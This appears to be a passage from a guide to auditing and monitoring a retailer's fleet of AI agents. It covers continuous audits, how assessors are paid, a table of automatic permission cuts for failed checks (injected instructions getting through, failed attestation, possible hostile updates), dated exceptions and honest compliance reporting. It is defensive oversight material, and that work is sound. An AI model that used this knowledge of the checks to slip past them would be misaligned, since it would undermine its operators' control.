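ETSI (2026) argued in January that audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for AI systems that keep changing through updates and retraining. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (ETSI, 2026) provides a method for automated, ongoing assessment, intended to support the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires after a product reaches the market. The retailer's nightly checks and daily live tests could supply much of the data. A person would still have to decide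 whether the checks measure the right things, because an automated audit can repeatedly report the wrong number.

The supply of assessors is growing, at least in Britain. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cites a count of 111 AI security providers, up from 66 in the previous study. Of the 50 providers that completed the questionnaire, 86% had heard of the European baseline standard and 45% said they knew it in detail. Penetration testing was the dominant service. Coverage was strongest for secure design and development and somewhat weaker for later phases, including maintenance.

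The providers were describing their own services after seeing only short summaries of the principles, so the survey can't show how good their work is. Penetration testing, the dominant method, can show that somebody could break into the retailer's agent on a given day, but not that 380 of 400 agents received last month's patch. The carrier may need both results and should check which one the assessor's report contains.

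The operator or supplier usually chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient competitor. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses obstacles to a trusted assurance market and possible ways to raise its quality.

A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that how auditors are paid matters. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more accurately, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several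 things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

The carrier could copy much of this cheaply. It could choose the assessor from a short list, have the retailer pay a fixed fee whatever the result, and repeat a few of the tests itself. Ten retailers that use the same delivery system could share the cost through one fund. A small operator with a low-risk agent probably doesn't need an outside assessor, since the money would be better spent on patching.

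### When a check fails

A check does little if the agent keeps the same permissions after failing it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The retailer can also apply such rules to failed checks, and respond more strongly when there are signs of an intruder.

| Failed check | Immediate response | Before normal access returns |
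|---|---|---|
| Unregistered agent | Refuse its keys | Find the owner, then register and test it or shut it down |
| Missing report or outdated protection | Reduce it to read-only access at the agreed time limit | Update it and repeat the check |
| Marked instruction or blocked address gets through | Make every agent with the same configuration read-only | Fix the cause and retest every route |
| Agent's key permits a forbidden action | Remove the permission across the fleet | Search the order server's log for earlier use, then retest |
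| Unexplained hash or failed attestation | Suspend the agent and save a copy of the machine | Investigate, rebuild, issue new credentials and retest |
| Stop drill takes too long | Lower the fleet's rate limit | Repeat the drill within the agreed time |

**Reduced permissions** are the right response to most failures. **Suspension** makes sense when the retailer no longer knows what the machine is running.

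If half the fleet fails attestation in the same minute, the most likely cause is that someone forgot to update the list of approved hashes, but it could also be a hostile update. The system should automatically restrict the whole fleet to read-only access and call the person on duty, who can check the list in a few minutes. It should not automatically accept the new hashes to restore service, because that would also approve a hostile update.

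The retailer must clean or rebuild the machine before introducing new credentials, or an intruder who is still there will steal them too. The old keys, including any that the carrier issued, should stop working immediately. The retailer should tell the carrier about the incident the same day. If customers' data leaked, the legal reporting deadlines may already be running.

Someone should also find out how long the protection was broken. The fault began between the last test it passed and the first one it failed, and the best reason to test often is to shorten that period. A daily test leaves staff at most one day's 20,000 address changes to review, while a quarterly test could leave them 1.8 million.

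The retailer can allow a **dated exception** when it can't fix a failure in time, for example because a new filter breaks on Polish text and the old one is past its limit. The record should name the agents, the failed check, the reason, the protection used in the meantime and the person who approved the exception. The approver shouldn't be the person whose service would stop without it. The identity service should store the expiry date and automatically restrict the agents on that date, because people forget to withdraw exceptions.

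Agents with an exception still count as non-compliant. If 380 of 400 agents are current and 12 of the other 20 have exceptions, the retailer should report 95% current, 3% under exception and 2% failing. Reporting 98% compliance would treat the 12 agents with exceptions as if they had been repaired. Renewing an exception once is reasonable, but after a third request the retailer should replace the part or withdraw the permission that makes it dangerous.

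**The retest** should repeat the failed check with a new marked phrase or test address, preferably run by a different person. Staff should also test a few agents that passed, in case the repair broke something else. They should restore write access to a small group first, as they would after a routine update.

If the carrier ends the contract at the first reported failure, the retailer's staff will learn to report fewer failures. The contract could instead give the retailer a fixed time to repair problems it finds and reports itself, and let the carrier cancel the keys at once if it discovers a problem that the retailer knew about and concealed.
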